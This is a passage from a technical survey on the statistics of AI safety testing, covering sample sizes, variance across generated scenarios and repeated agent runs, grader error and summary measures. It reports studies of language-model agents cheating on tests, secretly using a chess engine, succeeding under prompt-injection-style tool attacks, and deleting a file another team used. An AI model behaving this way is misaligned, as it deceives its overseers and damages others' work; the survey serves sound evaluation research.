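Even a statistically sound interval applies only to the agent that was tested. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained agents with several safe-learning methods, five times per method, and used PyDSMC to check the best run of each, with a relative error of 2.5% and a limit of six hours. In a simple car-racing task, the checked agent from the Lagrangian version of PPO was safe, but Sauer suspects that most of the other runs had not learned to be safe. None of the methods' agents reached the goal in that task.

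### How many levels to test

The number of trials a test needs depends on the highest failure rate people will tolerate. If that rate is r, a test needs about 3/r independent levels without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below r. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars must therefore crash less than once per 100 million miles, and showing this by random driving would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

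The tolerable rate depends in turn on how much people will use the agent. Over N independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which is close to rN when that product is small. Keeping it below ε therefore requires a failure rate of about ε/N, and a clean test of about

n = 3N/ε

levels. For a delivery robot that will make 10,000 trips, with a tolerable chance of 10% that any of them ends in an accident, n is 300,000. A simulator may manage that. For chatbots the numbers are out of reach. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times, and ruling out that rate directly would take three billion clean trials.

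If a test allows no failures, many good agents will also fail it. Researchers can allow one or two failures if they decide this before the test and use more levels. The table shows how many levels are needed to establish that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

| Failures allowed | Levels needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% | At a true rate of 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
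| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

An agent twice as safe as required will usually fail all three tests, so the developer should aim for a failure rate well below the limit or plan a much larger test. The probability that a sufficiently safe agent passes corresponds to statistical power in a comparison of two methods.

Developers who fix an agent after each failure and test it again need a stricter standard. A mouse that fails in 1% of mazes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 mazes without a failure. If a developer makes 20 fixes that don't change this failure rate and tests each version on 300 fresh mazes, the chance that at least one version passes is 63%. A developer who plans for up to five rounds can keep the total chance of a false pass to 5% by requiring 99% confidence in each round, which raises the number of levels needed to rule out a failure rate of r from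 about 3/r to 4.6/r.

All these numbers rest on the assumption that each use is a new start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much changes when an agent can keep trying. It covers tests of dangerous abilities, where the harmful event is the agent's success. In one published test, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps of a dangerous task. A developer might want at most a 1% chance that a model completes the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. The test results support this for at least 169 single-step attempts if every mistake sends the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the model keeps the steps it has completed.

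Both figures assume that the chance of success at each step stays below the same limit whatever has happened before. One hidden cause shared by all attempts is enough to make this assumption false. Suppose the model succeeds at every step in 1% of deployments, perhaps because of a tool that the test didn't include, and at none in the rest. A two-step task then has a 1% chance of completion, but multiplying the chances for the two steps as if they were independent gives 0.01%.

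## Language-model agents tested in generated scenarios

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it act, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model declares the task finished. Safety scores for these agents depend on which situations the testers used and how often they ran the agent, just as much as scores for agents tested in mazes do. Language models also often write the scenarios, play the people in them and grade the results, which adds further randomness to the scores.

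### What takes the place of a level

For language-model agents, a level is a scenario with a task, some tools and a simulated system to use them on. The closest equivalent to a maze generator is a program that breaks a working system at random. *NETPRESS* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), later renamed NetArena, presents such a program for computer networks. One of its test systems is a small online shop that Google published as a demonstration. The shop consists of eleven programs, such as the shopping cart and the payment service, which run on Kubernetes, a system for managing many programs at once. Thirteen policies set which program may contact which. The generator damages these policies, for example by changing a port number or opening a connection that should be closed. A text template then turns the list of wrong connections into a request, and the agent repairs them one command at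 a time.

The simulated shop also lets testers measure safety without reading transcripts. The software checks the connections as the agent works. An episode counts as safe only if every intermediate state satisfies the rules, so an agent that deletes a running program fails the safety test even if it goes on to make a correct repair.

Other scenarios come from language models. In Anthropic's tool Petri, a person writes a short instruction, one model plays the user and simulates the tools, and another grades the conversation. A related tool, Bloom, also has a model write the scenarios from a description of the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

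A model that writes test scenarios is a level generator with an unknown distribution. If asked for 100 scenarios, it may produce many versions of the same few ideas, and testers often create even more versions by using a program to swap names, dates and amounts. Simulated users add randomness too. A model playing an impatient customer phrases each complaint differently, and the agent may give in to one phrasing and resist another. If the same model plays every user, its habits, such as giving up after the first refusal, bias all the results in the same direction, and running more conversations won't remove that bias.

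The variance formula for mazes extends to such a test. Suppose a model writes G separate sets of scenarios with I ideas in each, a program makes S variants of each idea, and one agent attempts each variant N times. The squared standard error of its failure rate is

V_set/G + V_idea/(GI) + V_variant/(GIS) + V_attempt/(GISN).

In an invented example, the failure rate is 10%, with standard deviations of 3 percentage points between sets, 15 between ideas and 5 between variants of one idea. One set of 20 ideas, with five variants each and five attempts per variant, makes 500 runs and has a standard error of 4.7 points. Pooling the runs as if they were independent, the mistake that Milletarì and Kundu simulated, would give 1.3 points. Using the 500 runs for five attempts at each of 100 different ideas, without variants, lowers the true standard error to 3.6 points. Spreading those 100 ideas over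 four separately written sets lowers it to 2.5 points.

"Repeatable" can mean that a score stays similar when testers rerun the same scenarios, or that it stays similar when they generate new ones. Rerunning the same scenarios varies only the attempts and the simulated user's replies. To learn how much a score from a tool like Bloom would change with a new set of scenarios, testers have to generate the set several times, because V_set is undefined for a single set, just as V_run is undefined for a single training run.

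### Two thousand tasks, fifteen kinds of fault

Zhou and colleagues tested five agents, built from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on small and large sets of generated tasks. On 150 repairs in the online shop, GPT-4o with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and actions, had similar success and safety rates to Qwen with a few worked examples in its instructions. On 2,000 repairs, the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe.

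The paper plots these rates without giving the exact figures, but its 95% intervals use the simple formula for a proportion. For a safety rate near 50%, that formula gives ±8 percentage points with 150 tasks and ±2.2 with 2,000. A five-point difference between two agents would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance with 150 tasks, but clear with 2,000.

This formula treats all tasks as independent, but each repair is one of 15 kinds, five with a single basic fault and ten with a pair of them. If the generator draws the kinds evenly, the 2,000 tasks contain about 133 of each. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.1 between tasks of one kind, the design effect is 14.2, and the 2,000 tasks are equivalent to about 141 independent ones. The 150 tasks are equivalent to about 79. The effective number cannot exceed 15/0.1 = 150, however many tasks the generator makes from these templates,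 so adding a sixteenth kind of repair would help more than another thousand tasks.

This matters only for claims about network faults in general. If the claim is only about these 15 kinds, the simple formula is adequate, and the difference between the two agents is probably real.

The small test sets probably differed from the large ones in their mix of tasks as well as their size. Zhou and colleagues report that success rates across all agents and applications averaged about 24%, but 38% on small sets. With 150 independent tasks, a single agent's success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a 14-point gap.

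### The same agent, run again

A language-model agent can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, with identical settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this changes scores on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects. Automated tests decide whether the agent's code changes solve each problem. The researchers paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds and ran every pair through the full set ten times at each of two levels of randomness, for 60,000 attempts in all.

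The best and worst of each agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median standard deviation, a comparison with 80% power needs about 9 repeats per agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. Many published improvements of 2 or 3 points are based on one run per agent.

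These figures are for task success on one benchmark, and safety scores vary by a different amount between repeats. If an agent misbehaves in 4% of attempts at 500 tasks, the standard deviation between repeats is at most about 0.9 points. But smaller differences also matter for safety, since going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of incidents.

An agent can act differently from one run to the next even when deliberate randomness is turned off. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable one, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice. For example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens about a problem in Django, a web framework. The first run then continued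 with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first looked in one specific file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues observe that the spread of scores never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose. The largest rise, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, isn't statistically significant, because with ten runs at each setting one standard deviation has to be about twice the other. Their data show that scores at temperature 0 aren't perfectly repeatable, but don't show that they are less stable than scores at higher temperatures.

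Repeating a test on the same 500 tasks makes the score much more precise for those tasks, but only slightly more precise for similar software problems in general. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks in a scaffold called R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeats. The variance between attempts at one task is therefore about 0.015² × 500 = 0.11, which is half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. The other half comes from differences between tasks, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.5. Ten repeats reduce the standard error from 1.5 to 0.5 points for these 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 points for similar problems in general.

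Repeats do reveal something that a single run can't, which is how often a task goes a certain way at least once. If c of m attempts at a task had some outcome, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include it is

1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaged over all tasks, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% on a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five. It solved only 15.5% five times out of five. For a programmer who can discard bad attempts, the middle figure is encouraging. If the outcome were a deleted database, the same figure would be the relevant risk for anyone who gives the agent each task five times.

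### Names, wording and scaffolds

Some choices that testers make without much thought change the score more than repeated runs do. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) changed only what the agent could read about a tool. In one benchmark, Agent Security Bench, an attacker tries to get the agent to use a harmful tool, and many of these tools have revealing names such as "DNSPoisoning". The researchers replaced these with neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration" and left the attacks and the scoring unchanged. The share of runs in which attacks succeeded rose from 37% to 48% for GPT-5-mini and from 21% to 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

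Each version of the test had 540 runs per model, but the change applies to a whole tool at a time, so Karamchandani and colleagues treat the 36 tools as clusters. For GPT-5-mini, this gives a 95% interval of 4.4 to 19.1 points for the increase. Treating the runs as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 5.8 to 17.5 points.

In a second benchmark, MCPTox, where the tools have neutral names, explicit threat names lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5-mini by 11.0 points. Harmless names of the same length and format lowered it by 8.5 points, so most of the effect on that model came from something other than the threatening words. The cause has not been identified. Two byte-identical versions of the test also gave results about 2 points apart, which shows that a difference of that size can occur without any change to the test. On a third benchmark, AgentDojo, threatening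 names hardly changed the attack success rate (−0.5 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +2.5).

An instruction against cheating can have a larger effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which they were supposed to find a hidden text on their own, and audited every run for cheating, such as looking up the published solution. The cheating rate was 33.0% without any warning and 8.5% with the strictest of three instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure.

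Kouremetis also reports that stricter instructions made four models cheat more. The study has 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, exercise and instruction, so each of those four claims is based on comparing 23 runs with 23 others. A model that cheats 10% of the time under every instruction would appear to get worse by chance in about 40% of such comparisons. The drop in cheating across all 22 models is much better supported than the rise in any one of them.

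Adding one definition to a scenario can even reverse its result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra is told that the test measures its ability to play chess, while a strong chess program is available on the same computer. Astra secretly used the program in 20 of 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own reasoning, and Astra used the program in none of five games. If the definition had no effect, the chance that the only five games without the program would be the five with the definition is about 1 in 53,000. Hoang argues that the original wording allowed tools to count as part of the model's ability. If so, it is debatable whether Astra cheated in the 20 games at all.

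The scaffold also affects scores. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Changing the temperature reversed the ranking of two other models. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was made from, by 34.4% to 23.9% at the recommended settings, but lost by 19.2% to 22.3% at temperature 0. With ten runs of each model at each temperature, both differences are far larger than the noise between runs. A report that names only the model omits the scaffold and temperature, which can change the result.

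### When the grader makes mistakes

In a maze, a program can see whether the mouse is on the trap. Whether an agent cheated often takes judgement, and testers increasingly leave it to another language model. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the expected measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p).

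Karamchandani and colleagues wrote an automatic scorer for MCPTox that caught 95.3% of the attacks in the published labels (s) and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other cases (f). A scorer this good would measure a true rate of 50% as 48%, but it would measure a true rate of 0.8% as 1.5%, almost twice as much. More runs do not reduce this error. A tester who knows s and f can correct for it by computing (measured rate − f)/(s − f), but at such low rates the result depends heavily on f, which is itself uncertain.

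Missed cases make the measured rate too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating. It checked the monitor against examples that people had found, but warns that the monitor may still miss some cheating, so it reports its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right, since two graders who passed every item would agree perfectly and miss every failure. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 out of 100 items, both fail five, and disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time, but graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time. Each grader in the example fails ten items, and the other fails only five of those.

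Testing the grader on a random sample has the same weakness as testing an agent on random levels. In another of Jarmak's examples, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. The remedy is again to include a set number of known failures.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into programming and command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on judgement. Detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent that invents a different trick can still go undetected.

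The definition of a failure can matter as much as the grader's accuracy. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent uses the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses the request. By that rule, attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 48% of runs with the original tool names. Karamchandani and colleagues exclude runs with a refusal, so their rate for the same runs is 37%. Results also depend on how crashed runs are counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. The measured effect of neutral names was 12.0 points if these runs counted as failed attacks, 13.2 if they counted as missing and 13.9 if they counted as successful attacks.

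### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests covering many current models. It scores 20 models on reward hacking by taking the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios and averaging the 25 shares. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant was run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

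Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have 4.1%. A rate of about 4% could come from an agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first agent would be predictable and probably easy to fix, or might have met a badly worded task, as in Hoang's chess example, while the second could cheat in any scenario.

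Faisal gives a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its meaning depends on how Gray Swan computed it. One common method repeatedly draws 25 scenarios at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average each time. If all the cheating came from a single scenario, that method would give an interval of 0% to 12%. If the agent cheated in one run out of five in each of five scenarios, the interval would be about 0.8% to 7.2%, close to the published one. But treating the 125 runs as independent also gives roughly 1% to 8%, wherever the cheating occurred. Only the results for each scenario can show whether the cheating was concentrated or spread out, and they should appear next to the average.

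Some rankings are secure even without them. The table gives the difference between two models' rates in standard errors, and values above about 2 would count as significant. One column assumes 125 independent runs per model. The other assumes the worst case, in which a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, so five runs of it give no more information than one.

| Comparison | Difference in points | If all runs are independent | If each scenario is all or nothing |
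| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 46.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |

The gap between the best models and the two worst is far too large to be due to chance. It would still be 2.9 standard errors if each model either always or never cheated in each of the 11 environments. The order among the best models is uncertain, as is the order of the two worst. The comparison between the two Claude Opus models depends on how the cheating was distributed across environments.

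These calculations are cautious in one respect, because they ignore that all models face the same scenarios. If two models tend to cheat in the same ones, a paired comparison would be more precise, and some of the closer differences might become significant. But 20 models form 190 pairs, so a few will differ significantly by chance. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios rather than drawing them from a defined distribution, so an interval can suggest how the rates might change with similar scenarios, but not how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

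### Safety training that happens once

All the intervals for language models above describe models that already exist. A claim about a safety training method needs several training runs. Because of the cost, developers usually apply such a method only once, to one large model, so the spread between runs is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-7B, on worked solutions to network-planning tasks. One copy saw only the easiest of three difficulty levels, two others saw only the medium or only the hardest, and a fourth saw a mixture. The copy trained on easy tasks followed the safety rules surprisingly well at all three levels, better than those trained only on harder tasks. The researchers trained only one copy on each set, so a different random seed might have changed the ranking. The easy set also had 800 examples, while the two harder sets had 600 each, so the difference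 in the amount of training could explain the result.

The same limit applies to the ten repeats of DeepSWE-preview. They show that this particular model solves about ten points more than Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at the recommended settings. Because all ten repeats used the same weights, they cannot show whether training Qwen3-32B again in the same way would add five points or fifteen.

The 2026 study *Teach it to stop, not just to click* repeated the training of a language-model agent with five seeds, and success rates ranged from 0 to 86%. This shows that the outcome of such training can depend almost entirely on the seed. However, the experiment tried to repair one particular weakness, so the spread doesn't carry over to the safety training of large commercial models. Sellam and colleagues also found that results varied with the seed when they retrained language models.

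A developer can measure part of the spread affordably by repeating only the safety training. This stage usually follows a much longer and more expensive one, in which a general model learns from large amounts of text. The developer could train that same general model for safety with, say, five different seeds and test all five results on the same scenarios. This would give a rough estimate of V_run for the safety training, but it would not include the variation from repeating the earlier stage.

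Researchers outside the large companies can repeat the whole process only with small models. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning in their simulated network, their hardware could handle at most half a billion parameters. It is not known whether the spread between seeds grows or shrinks with model size, so results from small models are a reason to check large models but cannot replace those checks.

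Comparing successive releases doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. Google's Gemini 4 models have cheating rates from 8.0% to 19.5% in Gray Swan's test, but they differ in more than their seeds, as do Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

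## How to summarise and report the results

An average over levels or training runs doesn't show where the failures occurred. Suppose researchers train ten mice with the same method but different training seeds, and each mouse plays each of 1,000 held-out mazes ten times. Eight of the mice step on the trap in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3% of episodes, and the other two in 38% and 58%. The average failure rate is 11%, but no mouse has a rate close to that.

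Researchers developed most standard summary tools to measure ability. In a safety test, a tool that gives little weight to outliers can hide the two bad mice, which are the main finding.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the results at hand. For the ten mice it works like this:

1. Draw ten failure rates at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it. Some mice will appear twice or more and others not at all.
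2. Average the ten drawn rates.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The resulting interval runs from about 2% to 24%. The usual formula, mean ± t × s/√n, gives −3% to 25%, which includes impossible negative rates.

For methods tested on several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap. It resamples runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs, and then computes the summary over all tasks. When they checked the bootstrap against 200 runs of one Atari algorithm, the 95% intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

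Stratifying treats the tasks as fixed. That suits a benchmark of 26 named games, but generated levels are a random sample, so for a claim about new levels the bootstrap has to redraw the levels too. In a table with one row per mouse and one column per maze, the researcher draws both rows and columns with replacement, keeping all the episodes from a maze together. Drawing single episodes instead would repeat the pooling mistake. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) gives the same method for language models, redrawing the test inputs and keeping all the repeated runs of an input together.

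A bootstrap also cannot account for a kind of agent that no training run produced. If all ten training runs produce safe mice, the interval reflects only the variation among those mice.

### Performance profiles and the interquartile mean

A performance profile puts all the results into one curve. For every possible score τ, it gives the share of runs that score higher:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σ_m (1/N) Σ_n 1[x_mn > τ].

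M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, x_mn is the score of run n on task m, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. When the scores are failure rates, a lower curve is better. Two of the ten mice fail more than 10% of the time and one fails more than 50% of the time, so the curve is at 20% for τ = 10% and at 10% for τ = 50%. Readers can choose their own limit and see how many agents exceed it. The area under the curve equals the average failure rate, so readers can also get the average from the profile.

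For a single summary number, Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the average and needs fewer runs than the median. On one Atari game, two algorithms scored more than 50 times as high as an average human, enough to distort an average over 55 games. The median isn't distorted by such scores, but it can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half of the games, and on the Atari 100k benchmark it took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably.

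For the ten mice, a quarter is 2.5 runs, which common software rounds down to two. The interquartile mean therefore leaves out the two safest mice and both of the dangerous ones. The average of the remaining 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3% is 2%. A paper that reported only this figure would make the method look almost harmless, even though it produced two dangerous mice in ten. With several tasks, the interquartile mean can drop a whole task. If every agent is dangerous in one task out of ten, those runs make up a tenth of all results, so they all fall into the discarded quarter.

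The interquartile mean can hide unsafe agents, even in a study that reports its results unusually well. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares eight methods for flying a simulated drone through a vertical loop without rising above a 3-metre ceiling. With CPO, a standard safe-learning method, the drone stayed below the ceiling in 70.0% of all episodes, but the interquartile mean of the ten agents' safety rates was 83.3%. These figures fit seven agents that were always safe and three that never were. Dropping the two highest and two lowest rates leaves five safe agents and one unsafe one, and 5/6 is 83.3%. With only two unsafe agents, the interquartile mean would have been 100%. The wide interval around the 83.3%, from 33.3% to 100%, should warn a careful reader.

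Readers can see all this because Yun and colleagues report several figures for each method. They trained every method ten times and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. Their tables list the share of safe episodes among all 10,000, the interquartile mean across runs with its interval, and the largest violation in metres. In the drone task, a method that punishes violations heavily has an interquartile mean of 100%, although about 0.1% of its episodes were unsafe. Its worst violation was 4 millimetres, compared with 2.41 metres for CPO, but a count of unsafe episodes would treat the two as equal. The tables also show how closely each agent followed the planned path. One method never broke the ceiling but had a typical position error of 3.71 metres, while Yun and colleagues' own method was just as safe with an error of 0.59 metres.

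The tables could be improved by including the lowest safety rate of any single run, so that readers wouldn't have to work out CPO's failures from fractions. For methods with no unsafe episodes, the tables also give an interval from 100% to 100%, because resampling ten identical numbers can only produce the same number. By the zero-failure bound, up to 26% of agents could still be unsafe after ten safe runs. Yun and colleagues' own method has support beyond this test, because they prove that it keeps the drone safe if their model of its motion is accurate and certain other conditions hold.

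Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, which suits safety better. It is the average shortfall from a target, with results better than the target counted as zero, so good runs cannot make up for bad ones. If the highest tolerable failure rate is 5%, the two dangerous mice exceed it by 33 and 53 points and the other eight don't exceed it, so the optimality gap is 8.6 points. Researchers should still report that this comes from two mice out of ten, because ten mice that each exceeded the limit by 8.6 points would give the same number.

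### Average costs and bold type

A method can count as safe because its average cost is below a limit, even when individual runs or levels are far above it. For example, one of Tetteh and Fleming's first five racetrack agents exceeded the limit, although the five met it on average. Reporting the share of runs and of levels above the limit would reveal this. It would also give less weight to the tiny differences in average cost that separated safe methods from unsafe ones in CRAX.

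Bold type in a results table can also mislead. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs per method and robot. The best method is in bold, as is every method that is not significantly worse. On one robot, a method with an average success rate of 70.3% is in bold, while another with 90.2% is not. The first method's success rate had a standard deviation of 26.4 points between runs, so five runs could not establish that it was worse than the best method, which averaged 91.2%. The second method's standard deviation was only 0.7 points, so five runs were enough to show that it was slightly worse.

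Gilewicz and colleagues point this out themselves. In a safety table, the same rule would favour unpredictable methods. Intervals for the difference from the best method would be more informative. The usual formula puts the first method between 54 points worse and 12 points better than the best, and the second between 0.1 and 1.9 points worse.

### Clustered standard errors

Levels often come in groups, for instance when a generator makes many variations of one template. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models that have this structure. The formula he gives is, apart from a negligible correction,

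SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where n is the number of results, s_ic is result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. In words, add up the deviations from the average within each cluster, square each of these sums, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. If the results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations pile up before the squaring and the standard error grows.

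Suppose a mouse plays 100 mazes, ten from each of ten templates, and fails all ten mazes from one template but no others. The failure rate is 10%. The deviations from this rate add up to 10 × 0.9 = 9 for the bad template and 10 × (−0.1) = −1 for each of the other nine. The squares of these totals sum to 81 + 9 = 90, so the correct standard error is √90/100, or about 9.5 percentage points. The formula for independent mazes gives 3 percentage points.

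Miller compared the two formulas on real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, although that test also has several questions per passage. Nobody can tell from a test's structure alone how much the clustering matters, so Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

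Miller relied on the normal approximation and considered bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases. Bowyer and colleagues have since argued against using the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The example with ten templates shows one reason. If the mouse had failed in one maze of each template, the deviations in every cluster would add up to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the clustered standard error would be zero. With so few clusters, the formula can give a standard error that is far too small or far too large, and a Bayesian or mixed-effects model of the clusters is safer.

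The calculations are now easy. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that uses decades-old methods to compute clustered and paired confidence intervals from a table of individual results. A researcher with several trained agents still needs the four-term formula or a bootstrap over both runs and levels.

Miller also warns against lowering a language model's temperature to get steadier scores. This matters for safety because it can hide failures. Suppose a model has to choose between a harmful and a harmless answer in a single word, and picks the harmful one 20% of the time in every scenario. At temperature 0 it always picks the more probable word, so the measured failure rate falls to 0%. The score is steady, but people may not be using the model at that temperature.

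### The worst levels

An agent can have a low average failure rate and still be dangerous on a few levels. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this as the average result on the worst stated share of levels, such as the worst 5%. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, introduced it as a test for agents trained on generated levels, because they considered the usual hand-designed test levels arbitrary. Their procedure has four steps:

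1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Let the agent play each level ten times and find the levels where it succeeded least often.
3. Let it play those levels again and average its success in the new episodes only.
4. Do this for every training run, and report the mean and standard error over runs.

In a robot navigation task, the training methods they compared had similar success rates over all levels but differed clearly on the worst ones. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) adopted the procedure in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, with ten training runs per method. A safety test can use it with failure rate instead of success rate, provided that step 1 removes only levels where harm is unavoidable. Each agent has its own worst levels, so a comparison of two agents scores them on different levels.

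The new episodes in step 3 are essential, because the levels with the worst results are partly the ones where the agent was unlucky. Gilewicz and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated agent that succeeds half the time on every level, so that no level is harder than any other. If it plays each level four times, chance alone produces these results:

| Successes in four episodes | Share of levels |
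| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

The "worst" quarter consists of the 6.25% of levels without a success and another 18.75% with one success in four. Its average success rate is

(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25)/25 = 0.1875.

With 2,000 simulated levels, Gilewicz and colleagues got 0.19 when they scored the chosen levels on the same episodes they had used to choose them. Scoring those levels on fresh episodes gave 0.49, and the difference from the true value of 0.5 could be due to chance. For their robots, they therefore used cross-fitting. They ran two separate passes of four episodes per level, ranked the levels on one pass and scored them on the other, then swapped the passes and averaged the results.

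Ranking levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another made a large difference on real results. On one robot, the best method had a success rate of 91.2% over all levels and also 91.2% on the quarter of levels ranked worst. Ranking and scoring on the same four episodes would have given about 71% for that quarter, even if all levels were equally hard. On another robot, the same method's success rate fell from 51.1% overall to 41.1% on the worst quarter, so some of that robot's levels really were harder.

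Fresh episodes give a fair estimate for the chosen levels, but the ranking may have included easy levels where the agent had bad luck and missed some of the worst levels. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on a quarter of the levels and 90% of the time on the rest, so its true average on the worst quarter is 50%. If the levels are ranked using four episodes each, those episodes give an average of about 44% for the chosen quarter, while fresh ones give about 61%. With ten episodes per level for the ranking, fresh ones give about 55%.

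On average, the true value for the tested levels always lies between the two estimates. The original estimate can be too low because the levels were chosen for having the lowest scores in those same episodes. The fresh estimate can be too high because the chosen levels may not be the ones that are truly worst. Since the fresh estimate makes the agent look safer, a cautious report gives both estimates and the number of episodes used to rank the levels.

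Some researchers go further and report only the worst result. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores game characters by their minimum over 5 to 50 level seeds, depending on the game. Over 50 seeds of a game with a mouse and cats, an agent trained with PPO averaged about 3,031 points, but its minimum was 595. Lucky levels don't affect the minimum, and using it saves time because a program can stop testing a character after one bad enough result.

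As a safety score, however, the minimum depends on how many levels the test includes. If an agent fails disastrously on 2% of levels, a test with five levels includes such a level about 10% of the time, and a test with 50 levels about 64% of the time. Testing the same agent on more levels will therefore usually produce a worse score. The largest violation has the same problem, so reports should state the number of episodes alongside it and compare methods only if they had equally many. The average over a fixed share of levels stabilises as the number of levels grows.

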